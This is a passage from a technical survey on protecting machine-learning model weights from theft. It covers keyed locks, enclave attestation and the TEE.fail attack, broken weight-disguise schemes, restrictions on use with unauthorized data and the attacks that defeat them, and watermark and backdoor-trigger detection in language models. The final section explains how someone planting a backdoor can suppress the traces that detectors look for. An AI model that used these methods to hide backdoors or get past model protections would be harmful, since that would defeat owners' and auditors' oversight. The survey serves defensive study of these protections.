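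In the second attack, the researchers applied random subsets of the key's correct swaps, 100 subsets of each size. Recall stayed near zero until a subset contained more than 90% of the key. This suggests that a smaller fragment would be of little use to a thief, but it doesn't rule out a gradual search for the key. Such a search needs a signal that rises with each correct swap. Recall doesn't provide one below 90%, but the probability that the model assigns to a fact the thief already knows might. Nobody has reported such a search on these models.

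In the third attack, the researchers tried to identify the swappable weights from their sizes. This partly worked, but it did not show which units to swap with which.

The paper lists several limitations. The models are tiny by current standards, the three attacks do not cover everything a determined thief with the weights could try, and there is no proof that the lock is secure. The key for the smaller model is also only about 6 kilobytes, so an employee who wanted to leak the private version could post the key as easily as a password.

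### Why hidden facts are an easier test than a hidden skill

One invented biography reads roughly, "Alice is a 42-year-old doctor who enjoys swimming and earns $83,472." The salaries are random, so a thief can't infer Alice's from those of 200 other people. A thief with half the biographies therefore has a retraining baseline of zero on the other half, however much computing power he has. Training can raise recall of that other half only by reactivating the stored facts. The test checks for that kind of leakage, but it doesn't cover a thief who relearns what the lock hides.

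A skill is different because training on some examples of it also improves a model's performance on others. If someone fine-tunes a model on half of a collection of Spanish texts, the model will also handle much of the other half. In the tiered-model experiments, the researchers trained an ordinary model of the same design on the same 2 billion tokens of Spanish, and its error on Spanish text was nearly the same as the keyed model's. A thief with that much Spanish text would gain almost nothing from the key.

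The interesting case is a thief with only a little Spanish text. The hidden Spanish might give him a head start, because the swappable weights have already learned the language and are merely in the wrong places. Let $T(n)$ be the performance he reaches by training the leaked public model on $n$ examples, and $B(n)$ what he would reach by training an ordinary model on the same examples. The lock hides the skill well if

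$$T(n) - B(n) \approx 0$$

for every $n$, including small ones. The researchers measured something like this for the biographies but did not run their attacks on Spanish or instruction-following. They offer advanced virology research as an example of what an owner might want to restrict. That would involve skills as well as isolated facts, so the biography result is only weak evidence that the lock would hold there.

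### Where the good weights exist while the model runs

In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, Khan (2025) puts the key check in the program that runs the model. Just before the last layer, the program scrambles the model's intermediate numbers, and it undoes the scrambling only for users with the right key. Khan assumes that nobody can remove this step. That is reasonable for a service on the owner's server, but a thief with the leaked files can run them with a program that leaves the step out. The only protection left would be a password lock, in which the model is trained to print a refusal when the question lacks a key.

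A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. It keeps code and data secret even from the computer's own operating system, and so from whoever administers the computer. Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Arm TrustZone are common versions. An owner can have the good weights appear only inside an enclave, but she needs to know that the customer's machine really has one. Remote attestation provides this evidence:

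1. The owner sends the customer an encrypted model file and the program that will run it.
2. The customer's machine loads the program into an enclave, and the processor calculates its hash, which would change if anyone altered the program.
3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. The owner checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, she sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
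5. The enclave decrypts the weights and answers the customer's questions.

The customer can use the model without being able to read its weights. This would suit a situation like Mistral's, where the customer needed only the model's answers. An employee who posted the file would have posted only encrypted data.

This arrangement depends on the processor's secrets staying hidden from the person who owns the processor. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack on servers with current DDR5 memory. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they recovered secrets from Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with such a key can pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave. The model owner's check then succeeds, and she sends the decryption key, which gives the attacker the complete, unprotected model.

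Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such attacks. This matters more when customers run the model on their own premises, because they can open up the machine. An employee who rents a server in a cloud company's data center normally cannot.

### Shielding only part of a model

Enclaves on ordinary processors are also slow and small. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown from running a whole network in an enclave at up to 50 times, and Wang and colleagues say an application usually gets about 10 megabytes of secure memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls running an entire state-of-the-art language model in an enclave impractical. Some graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in large models, now have enclaves too, but according to Liu, Ouyang and colleagues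 (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, mature support is largely limited to Nvidia's recent server chips. An owner who wants her model to run on phones or ordinary computers therefore needs another method.

The usual compromise is to keep part of the model in the enclave and run the rest on an unprotected GPU. Zhang and colleagues tested five such designs. Their thief could see everything outside the enclave. He also had a public model of the same kind and some answers from the protected model, fewer than 1% as many as there were training examples. He filled in the missing parts from the public model and trained the result on the answers. As a retraining baseline, a second thief had the same public model and answers but saw none of the protected model's weights.

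The table shows the thief's accuracy for one network on CIFAR-10 and his average accuracy, as a multiple of the baseline, over 12 combinations of network and dataset. The researchers designed TEESlice themselves.

| Design | What stays in the enclave | Thief's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
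| Serdab | The first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Simple operations, with the other layers scrambled | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| TEESlice | All the privately trained parts | 31.4% | 1.23 |
| Whole model shielded | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

Even SOTER, the best of the five older designs on average, removed only about a sixth of what the thief gained from an unprotected leak. ShadowNet removed none of it, and Zhang and colleagues could recover 95% of its scrambled weights. The multiples may exaggerate the damage, because the 19.9% baseline is low for a network that starts from a good public model. A more skillful thief would have a higher baseline, which would shrink all the multiples. But designs that leave the thief with a model more than 85% accurate would still be inadequate.

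Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness of the older designs on training the whole model on private data before deciding which part to hide, because by then what the model has learned is spread through all the layers. With TEESlice, the owner takes a public model as the exposed part, then trains small additional pieces on her private data and keeps all of those in the enclave. The thief sees only public weights, much as with an AdaLoc model that starts from a public one. Zhang and colleagues equate this protection with shielding the whole model, although the average multiple of 1.23 suggests that it is slightly weaker.

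### Scrambled weights on an unprotected GPU

For language models, researchers have put more effort into scrambling the weights that the GPU handles. Most of the work in such a model consists of multiplying a table of inputs $X$ by a table of weights $W$. The enclave can disguise $W$ by scaling its columns with secret factors $D$ and shuffling them in a secret order $\Pi$. The GPU multiplies $X$ by the disguised table, and the enclave cheaply undoes the disguise:

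$$(X W D \Pi)\,\Pi^{-1} D^{-1} = XW .$$

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain why designers settle for such simple disguises. Adding a table $R$ of random numbers to $W$ would hide it well, but the enclave would then have to calculate $XR$ and subtract it from the result, which is as much work as calculating $XW$ itself. The disguise therefore needs some structure that lets the enclave undo it with less computation, and a thief may be able to exploit that structure.

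That has happened repeatedly. *Game of Arrows* (2025) showed that scaling and shuffling leave the direction of each column unchanged, where a column is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. If the owner made her model by fine-tuning a public one, most of the arrows still point nearly the same way as in the public model, and the thief can match them up. The paper proposed a defense, ArrowCloak, which turns each arrow by adding a different multiple of one shared secret arrow $v$:

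$$\bar{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v .$$

Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak the following year. All the columns contain multiples of the same $v$, so an attacker who examines them together can estimate $v$ and remove it. In six tests, the attack matched at least 99.92% of the columns to their public counterparts without querying the protected model. The reconstructed classifiers' accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the originals'.

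ArrowCloak came with an argument that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving the claim requires showing that any method of breaking the lock would also solve Learning with Errors, but the argument only rewrote the lock so that it resembled that problem.

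Using more secret arrows would make the model harder to reconstruct, but it would also require more computation. In a test by Liu and colleagues on a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, raising the number from 64 to 512 reduced the reconstructed model's agreement with the original from 95.5% to 48.1%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Removing $r$ shared arrows from the output of a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs takes about $2 \times 768 \times r$ multiplications per token. With 512 arrows, that is a third more than the $768^2$ multiplications of the layer itself, so the enclave would do less work if it computed the whole layer without the GPU.

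Zhou and colleagues describe the published disguises as combinations of four operations: scaling, shuffling, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a few shared vectors. One attack worked against all five schemes they tested, including NNSplitter and ArrowCloak, and against all four operations combined. The disguises gave almost no protection. On average, the thief's model was 1.45 times as accurate as the retraining baseline, compared with 1.46 times for a thief who had the unprotected weights.

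They propose an extended scheme that also mixes rows and columns with one another. The same attack did no better on average than the baseline against this scheme. But they did not adapt the attack to it, and they say they do not claim the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop.

All these attacks on disguised weights rely on a public model that resembles the private one. If an owner trains from scratch and never publishes a related model, the thief has no such model to match the columns against, so the disguises may protect the weights better than these results suggest. This would not have applied to Miqu, because Mistral trained it from the public Llama 2.

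## Models that work only on authorized kinds of data

Applicability authorization restricts the data a model works on rather than who may use it. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the idea, trained an ordinary network to read house numbers in street photographs, and it also read 69.0% of digits scanned from envelopes correctly. A company that licensed such a network to a mapping firm could not stop the firm from sorting mail with it. After the researchers trained the network to fail on envelope digits, its accuracy on them was 14.2%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. It still read 88.4% of house numbers correctly, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary network.

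In this example, house numbers are the source domain, which is the kind of data the model should work on. Envelopes are the target domain, the kind it should fail on. The restriction applies even to the mapping firm, a licensed user, and it stays in place if a key leaks.

### Training a model to fail on chosen data

Developers usually want a model to cope with unfamiliar data. Non-transferable learning, the training method that Wang and colleagues devised, aims for the opposite. It treats the network as two parts. The feature extractor $\Phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the classifier $\Omega$ turns that list into an answer. The owner builds up the loss in three stages:

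1. She starts with $L_S$, the network's error on source images. Training on this alone would produce an ordinary model.
2. She subtracts $L_T$, the error on target images, so that training lowers the total by making the network worse on them. A factor $\alpha$ sets how much the target error counts, and a cap $\beta$ limits how much it can lower the total. The loss is now $L_S - \min(\beta, \alpha L_T)$.
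3. She multiplies $L_T$ by $L_{\text{dis}}$, a measure of how differently the extractor represents the two domains, which has its own factor $\alpha'$ and cap $\beta'$.

The result is

$$L = L_S - \min\big(\beta,\; \alpha\, L_T\, L_{\text{dis}}\big), \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \min\big(\beta',\; \alpha'\, \text{MMD}\big).$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the representations of two random source images, and $t$ and $t'$ those of two random target images. Then

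$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)], \qquad k(u,v) = e^{-\lVert u-v\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random images. The function $k$ is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones. The MMD is therefore zero if the extractor represents both domains alike, and large if each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other.

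The third stage is included because the second might change only the classifier. The extractor could still represent envelopes much like house numbers, and a thief could then repair the classifier with a few labeled envelopes. Multiplying the two terms prevents this because, if the extractor does not separate the domains, $L_{\text{dis}}$ is zero and errors on the target domain do not lower the loss.

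Wang and colleagues arrived at this design through information theory. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its label, $z$ for its representation and $n$ for the domain it comes from. The mutual information $I(z;n)$ measures how much the representation reveals about the domain. Ordinary training for unfamiliar data tries to bring it to zero, while non-transferable learning tries to raise it. They prove that

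$$I(z;x) - I(z;y \mid n) \;\ge\; I(z;n).$$

Making the representation less informative about target labels raises the left side of the inequality, but this is only an upper limit on $I(z;n)$, so $I(z;n)$ itself need not rise. The distance term is meant to raise $I(z;n)$ directly. An estimate of $I(z;n)$, from separate networks trained to guess the domain from the representation, did rise during training.

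The outer cap $\beta$ is necessary because the target error grows without limit. This error is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the right class. Without a cap, training could keep lowering the total loss by pushing $p$ closer to zero on target examples the network already gets wrong, while neglecting the source domain. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. If $L_{\text{dis}}$ is 1, the cap takes effect when $L_T$ reaches 10, where $p$ is about one in 22,000. After that, only better performance on the source domain can lower the loss.

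The inner cap $\beta'$ guards against a different imbalance, in which a large distance makes it possible to reach the outer cap even though $L_T$ is small. If $L_{\text{dis}}$ could reach 100, an $L_T of only 0.1 would reach the outer cap, and the network could still be giving the right class a probability of 90%. With the published settings, this cap is mostly a precaution. The MMD as defined above never exceeds 2. Wang and colleagues used five versions of $k$ with different widths, but even if they added all five, the factor $\alpha' = 0.1$ would reduce the maximum from 10 to 1, which equals $\beta'$.

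The method worked well on digits. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M shows the same digits on varied backgrounds. An ordinary network trained on MNIST-M classified 97.0% of MNIST digits correctly. The restricted network classified 11.7% correctly, while its accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

This approach works less well on harder data. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, introduced NTLBench, which compares five restriction methods on nine collections of images. DomainNet, one of the hardest, contains drawings, paintings and photographs of the same kinds of objects. An ordinary network classified 45.6% of source images correctly, but the original restriction method reduced this to 7.6%, which would make the model useless to the owner's customers. The owner would also have gained little protection, because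 the ordinary network's accuracy on the target domain was only 9.9%. A later method, H-NTL, kept source accuracy at 33.3%, while another, CUPI-domain, reduced it to 0.8%. These tests used a fairly small, old network design, and a larger one might have been able to restrict use on the target domain while staying accurate on the source. Averaged over all nine collections, the original method lowered source accuracy from 83.0% to 76.3%.

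### When the owner cannot list the forbidden data

An owner may not know what a thief will want to do with her model. For this case, Wang and colleagues devised a version that needs only source data and generates its own target domain:

1. The owner trains a generator, a network that turns random noise and a label into an image. She trains it against a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones and also names the class.
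2. Once the generated images resemble the source data, she freezes the discriminator and trains the generator to move away from the source, up to a set distance $d$.
3. She repeats this for five distances and four "directions". For each new direction she freezes a larger part of the generator, so that it cannot keep changing the images in the same way.
4. She uses all the resulting images as the target domain and trains the model with the loss above.

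The loss for the second step is

$$-\min(d,\ \text{MMD}) + L_{\text{label}},$$

where the MMD compares generated images with real ones, and $L_{\text{label}}$ is the discriminator's error in naming the class. The label term stops the generator from reaching the required distance by producing meaningless noise. A model that fails on noise would be no use as protection, since a thief wants to classify real images.

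The table compares the two versions' accuracy on the target domain for four pairs of digit collections. SVHN contains house numbers, USPS contains digits from envelopes, and SYN-D contains computer-generated digits on complicated backgrounds.

| Source → target | Ordinary model | Owner knew the target | Owner generated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M → MNIST | 97.0% | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| SVHN → USPS | 69.0% | 14.2% | 8.9% |
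| MNIST → SVHN | 33.3% | 13.1% | 20.8% |
| SYN-D → MNIST | 60.4% | 10.7% | 39.2% |

Generated images were usually an adequate substitute, but not in the last row. There, a model restricted to computer-generated digits still correctly classified 39.2% of plain handwritten ones, presumably because none of the substitute images looked enough like MNIST. An owner who doesn't know the target data cannot test her model on it, so she cannot tell which kinds of data her restriction has missed.

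### Is the authorized patch a key?

Wang and colleagues also combined the restriction with a visible mark on permitted images. The owner adds a faint pattern, the authorized patch, to all her source images, and these patched images form the source domain. The target domain contains the same images without the patch, plus generated images with and without it. A model trained this way on MNIST classified 98.5% of patched MNIST digits correctly. Its accuracy averaged 13.0% over the nine other combinations, which were unpatched MNIST and the four other digit collections with and without the patch.

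The patch is a key by the definition used for input locks, and anyone who can apply it to one image can apply it to any other. It is also a weak key, because the published recipe raises the red value of every pixel in an even-numbered row or column by a fixed amount (20, 80 or 100, depending on the data). Someone with one patched image and its original can recover the whole pattern by subtraction, and someone who knows the recipe but not the amount has at most 255 values to try. Wang and colleagues left it to future work to make the patch unique and hard to forge.

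A pattern that a network recognizes is difficult to protect against forgery, because the network has to accept the same pattern on images it has never seen. The owner could instead give each image a digital signature that nobody else could produce. But an ordinary program would have to check the signature before passing the image to the network, and a thief with the weights could run the network without that program.

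Unlike an ordinary input lock, this method can still restrict the model after the patch leaks. The MNIST model read only 7.7% to 17.7% of digits from the other collections correctly even when they carried the patch, so a thief who had the patch could use the model for little besides MNIST. The protection was weaker in other cases. A CIFAR-10 model scored 13.5% on photographs from a similar collection, STL-10, without the patch, but 42.3% with it, so a leaked patch would remove much of the protection.

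### The same training as an ownership test

To test ownership, the owner reverses the roles, using plain images as the source domain and the same images with a secret patch as the target domain. The model then works normally for everyone on plain images but fails on patched ones. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 89.2% of plain images and 81.7% of patched ones, while the marked network correctly classified 88.9% and 14.8%.

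One training method can serve both purposes because the loss only requires two groups of images that the network can tell apart. If a thief would want to use the model on the target domain, its failure there protects the owner. If nobody would send it such images except as a test, the failure doesn't affect users and serves as evidence of ownership. The patch works on any image of the right kind, unlike the trigger images of Adi and colleagues, which have individually chosen answers. The owner can therefore make as many test images as needed, and needs only black-box access to the suspect model.

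The owner still has to know how the patch affects independent models. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (Hong, Shen and Liu, 2024) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that scored 61.5% on patched images, 20 points lower than the one above. Suppose the owner sends 100 patched images and calls the suspect a copy if it gets 30 or fewer right. A network with a true accuracy of 61.5% would score that low less than once in 100 million tests, while a marked network at 14.8% almost always would. These odds do not cover an independent network that is unusually sensitive to the patch. The owner also needs the safeguards against false claims, a dated commitment and trials on independent models, when using the patch.

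Wang and colleagues tried to remove the mark with six methods designed for removing watermarks. Four fine-tuned the model for 200 passes over 30% of the training data, in one case along with unlabeled images from elsewhere. Another added a second watermark, and the last set 70% of the weights to zero. Accuracy on patched images never rose above 16.3%. They attributed the mark's survival to the model failing on a whole kind of image, rather than memorizing a few odd answers that later training can overwrite.

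### Removing the restriction with permitted data

The 2024 study by Hong and colleagues found a weakness that those attacks had missed. When the researchers made small changes to ordinary source images, such as adding a little noise, restricted models lost much more accuracy than an unrestricted one. The restricted models also tended to put the altered images in a single class with high confidence, the same class they gave for the target domain. This showed that the models had learned to fail on nearly everything except clean source images, not just on the target domain.

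This gives a thief a way to study and repair the failure without having any target data. The attack, called TransNTL, needs only a small set of labeled source images:

1. The thief makes altered versions of his images by adding noise, multiplying the pixels by random factors or blurring them.
2. He fine-tunes the model to classify the clean images correctly and to give the same answers for the altered versions.
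3. He steers the training toward weights that he could change slightly without much effect on the loss, because such solutions tend to work better on unfamiliar data.

For the second step he minimizes

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\, \max_{p}\ \text{KL}\big(f(p(x)),\, f(x)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on the clean images, $f(x)$ is the model's output for an image, and $p$ is one of the alterations. The KL term measures how much two outputs differ, and the maximum selects the alteration that currently changes the outputs most. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the KL term.

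In the attack on a CIFAR-10 model restricted from working on STL-10, plain fine-tuning on 10% of the source data left accuracy on STL-10 at 10.1%. Adding the altered images raised it to 44.8%, and adding the third step raised it to 49.7%.

NTLBench is the broadest test. Hong and colleagues restricted networks with five methods, using CIFAR as the source domain and STL as the target, and attacked each network with 10% of the training data. An unrestricted network scored 65.7% on the target domain. The last two columns of the table cover other kinds of thieves, and each figure in them is the best result from several attacks. SOPHON, in the last row, is a method for resisting fine-tuning.

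| Method | Before attack | TransNTL, with labeled source data | Fine-tuning on labeled target data | Adapting to unlabeled target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 9.9% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 60.1% | 72.9% | 56.7% |

TransNTL brought three of the first four methods to within about five points of the unrestricted network. The original method held up better, at 44.3%, but it did worse against a thief with unlabeled target images. Such a thief is realistic, since anyone who wants to use a model on some kind of data presumably has examples of it. Wang and colleagues had expected their models to defeat techniques that adapt a model to unlabeled data. Every restriction partly or largely failed against at least one of the six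 such techniques tested in the benchmark, although a thief without labels might not know which one had worked best.

The table lacks a retraining baseline, which for TransNTL would be the target-domain accuracy of a network trained only on the same 10% of source images. If that accuracy were 45%, stealing a model restricted with the original method would give a thief no advantage, while stealing an H-NTL model would give an advantage of nearly 19 points. The unrestricted network's 65.7% can't serve as this baseline because that network learned from all the training data.

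TransNTL also weakens both uses of the patch. In the 2024 study, Hong and colleagues raised the accuracy of a marked CIFAR-10 network on patched images from 9.5% to 38.3%, so a test with the threshold of 30 from the example above would no longer identify it as stolen. The owner could raise the threshold, but the attack brought a network marked with CUTI-domain to 54.0%, close to the ordinary network's 61.5%. On VisDA, a larger collection of images, accuracy on patched images reached 85.3%, compared with 94.0% for an ordinary network. When the patch was used to authorize data, the attack raised average accuracy on unauthorized data from 30.4% to 42.0% for a CIFAR-10 model restricted with the original method, and from 37.2% to 63.4% with CUTI-domain.

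The same study proposes including the altered source images in the original training so that the model already treats them normally. This repair blocked the attack completely on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, where target accuracy stayed at 10.0%. On VisDA, the attack still raised target accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%, only modestly below the 31.2% it reached without the repair. In both cases, the thief used the same alterations that the owner had trained against.

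### SOPHON and resistance to fine-tuning

A thief with labeled target data can train the model on the forbidden task. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *SOPHON* that the original restriction may help little in that case. They took a network trained on ten easy classes of photographs and tried to prevent its use on CIFAR-10. After 20 passes of fine-tuning, the restricted network reached 84.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 84.8% of an unrestricted one. A new network reached 62.7% in the same number of passes.

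Their aim was to make fine-tuning at least as hard as training a new model, so the retraining baseline is part of the design. The idea is to rehearse the theft during training:

1. The owner copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on target data for 50 steps, as a thief might, with randomly chosen settings.
2. She measures the copy's performance on the target domain after each step.
3. She adjusts the original model's weights so that such copies perform worse.
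4. She trains the original model on source data to restore its normal performance, and repeats the whole cycle hundreds of times.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\phi$ for a way of fine-tuning them, she is looking for weights that minimize

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[L_T(\phi(\theta))\big] + \mu\, L_S(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much performance on the source domain counts. The earlier method penalizes success on the target domain with the weights as they are. Here the penalty applies to the weights as they would be after the thief's training.

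The target error is again unlimited, and Deng and colleagues found that this often made training break down. They replaced the error instead of capping it. One replacement minimizes $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right class. This loss approaches zero as $p$ does, so training stabilizes once the model fails. It needs labels and blocks a single task, such as guessing race from photographs of faces, but can leave other uses of the same photographs intact. Another replacement trains the model to give every class the same probability, which needs no labels and blocks every classification of those images.

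In the paper's standard attack, the protected network reached at most 15.2% accuracy after 20 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. A new network reached 62.7%, so a thief would have done better to start with one. The protected network still scored 96.2% on its original task. The method also made it harder for a small image generator to learn to produce faces.

But the result depended on the thief's training procedure. Optimizers are the rules that turn errors into weight changes during training, and two common ones, Adam and Adadelta, did much better than the standard choice. With 30 more passes, they brought the protected network to 75.6% and 78.8%. Deng and colleagues report that this was 10.1 to 13.4 points above training from scratch but took the thief about ten times as many passes. Without the protection, his advantage would have been roughly 19 points, so SOPHON removed between a third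 and a half of it and made him use more computing time to get the rest. The short length of the owner's rehearsals is a likelier explanation for his partial success than the choice of optimizer, since the rehearsals also used Adam. They lasted 50 steps, while the thief's 50 passes came to about 12,500 steps.

SOPHON did worse in NTLBench. Its accuracy on the source domain was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an unrestricted network, and fine-tuning on 10% of the target data raised its target accuracy to 72.9%, the highest of the five methods. The older methods appear to resist this attack better, which is hard to reconcile with the 84.4% that Deng and colleagues reached after fine-tuning a model restricted with the original method. The two studies used different networks, and the thief in the SOPHON study had half of the CIFAR-10 training images. The benchmark's attack may have been too weak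 to repair some of the models. Low target accuracy after one attack is therefore poor evidence that a restriction would survive a stronger one.

Evidence about other kinds of models is also limited. Of the 11 methods in the survey that accompanies NTLBench, only one is for text. *Patronus* (2025) argues that existing work on resisting fine-tuning does not transfer easily to text-to-image models, because these models have several components and extensive prior knowledge. SOPHON's image generator was much simpler than these models.

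### Disguising forbidden data as permitted data

A thief can also leave the weights alone and change the images. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising*, trained a separate network to make target images look like source images. The attack, JailNTL, needs some unlabeled target images and 1% of the source data, and it works as follows:

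1. The disguising network alters a target image, and a discriminator tries to tell the result from real source images. Training the two against each other makes the disguise more convincing.
2. A second network tries to turn the disguised image back into the original. This only works if the disguise has preserved the content, so a cat has to remain a cat.
3. The restricted model's own answers guide further improvements. On source images, the model has a typical level of confidence and spreads its answers over the classes in typical proportions, and the disguising network learns to reproduce both.

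The thief then puts every target image through the disguising network before giving it to the model. For a CIFAR-10 model restricted with the original method, this raised accuracy on STL-10 from 9.8% to 61.4%. TransNTL reached only 27.2% with the same 1% of source data, even though it could change the weights. For an STL-10 model restricted the same way, JailNTL reached 39.8% on CIFAR-10.

Xiang and colleagues designed the attack for models on somebody else's server, where the thief sees only the model's scores for each class. He makes small changes to the disguise and uses their effect on the scores to estimate how to improve it. With leaked weights he could calculate this exactly, so the attack should be at least as easy. The repair against TransNTL may not help much against this attack, because it trains the model to accept slightly altered source images, and a well-disguised image already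 looks like a source image.

The thief's main obstacle is disguising unauthorized data as the authorized kind. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both contain ordinary photographs, but VisDA's two domains, computer renderings and real photographs of the same kinds of objects, differ much more. On VisDA, the attack raised accuracy on the target domain only from 6.7% to 21.7%.

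## What the owner and the thief can each detect

"Detectable" can describe a success for the owner or for the thief. Xu and colleagues use "detectability" for how reliably an owner can read her mark, but they also want the mark to be hard for anyone else to detect. Detection involves four separate questions, and the answers to most of them differ between the two kinds of protection.

| Question | Ownership verification | Active protection |
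|---|---|---|
| Can the owner find a copy? | Only if she can obtain or query it | Only if she can obtain or query it |
| Can she recognize a copy she has found? | Usually, if the mark has survived | Mostly while the lock still works |
| Can the thief see the protection? | Sometimes, with a good detector | Usually, from the bad answers |
| Can he tell that he has defeated it? | Rarely with certainty | Usually, by measuring accuracy |

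### Finding a copy and recognizing it

An ownership test requires contact with the copy, so it does nothing about private offline use, a limit that Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, also note for models on devices such as drones and heart monitors. The chance of catching a given copy is

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{contact}) \times P(\text{recognized} \mid \text{contact}) .$$

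Suppose an owner encounters 5% of the copies of her model. Improving her test to recognize 99% of them instead of 90% raises the chance of catching a given copy from 4.5% to just under 5%. Encountering twice as many copies would raise it to 9% with the weaker test.

A lock doesn't help the owner detect a leak either, unless it gets its key over a network. Oesch and colleagues describe a device that receives the key only after proving that it is in an approved state. The owner of such a system could notice a key request from an unknown machine, but a thief who understands the system will not send one.

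A lock may even make a leak less likely to be discovered. People became interested in miqu because it did so well on their tests. If the files had produced nonsense, few people would have bothered with them, and Mistral might have heard about the leak much later.

When the owner finds a suspect model, she learns more from a positive test than from a negative one. If she tests 50 models and three match, the other 47 may all have been built independently, or some may be copies whose marks are gone. She therefore cannot learn from her own cases how often thieves succeed in removing the mark.

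A lock can also help the owner recognize a copy. If a suspect model performs badly until she supplies her secret key, that is good evidence that it was copied from hers. But a thief who offers a working service has either removed the lock or set up the service to supply the key, so adding her key will probably change little.

### Signs of a watermark in the weights

Sutton and colleagues describe their lock as an "active" variant of their watermark. The locked model fails on ordinary images without the secret patch, while the watermarked model still works on them, so only a thief with the locked model has an obvious reason to look for protection.

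A thief who suspects a watermark has to search for it. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) defines a covert watermark through a guessing game. Someone flips a coin, trains an ordinary or a watermarked model depending on the result, and hands over the weights. The watermark is covert if no efficient method lets the recipient guess the result correctly noticeably more than half the time.

Early marks in the weights fail this test. Wang and Kerschbaum trained a detector on the weights of many marked and unmarked networks, and its accuracy exceeded 90% for all three schemes they tried, including the one by Uchida and colleagues. They then added such a detector to the owner's training, so that she minimizes

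$$E_0(w) + \lambda_1 E_R(w) - \lambda_2 \log D(w) .$$

The first two terms are the ordinary loss and the watermark loss, as in the scheme by Uchida and colleagues. $D(w)$ is the probability that the detector assigns to the weights being unmarked, so training favors weights that look unmarked. With this addition, the thief's detector was rarely more than 60% accurate, even though the thief knew the training data, the architecture and the layer that held the mark. *DICTION* (2022) reports that a later scheme also resisted a detector trained on 700 marked and 700 unmarked digit-recognition networks.

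Training hundreds of large language models to build a detector is impractical. A thief could instead fine-tune many small public models with and without a mark, but it is not known whether the resulting detector would work on a much larger model.

Triggers also leave detectable signs in a model. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier that fully separated image networks with trigger marks from unmarked ones. Newer tools for language models look for the trigger itself. They were designed to find malicious backdoors, which use the same mechanism as ownership triggers. Xu and colleagues caution that there is little evidence on how well these tools work against ownership marks.

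Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has a model generate text freely, since the output may repeat some of the examples used to train the backdoor. It then looks for recurring phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that gives a fixed reply, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 20%.

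This approach is better at finding triggers that are fixed phrases than triggers that are broad subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the free-writing step on a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A trigger that covers a whole subject, such as the medical questions Sun and colleagues use, should therefore be harder to find this way.

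A trigger can sometimes be found without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152. But someone who knows which statistic the method uses can suppress the trace while planting the backdoor, without weakening the backdoor. An owner can hide her mark this way only from detection methods she knows about when she inserts it, while the thief can wait for better ones.

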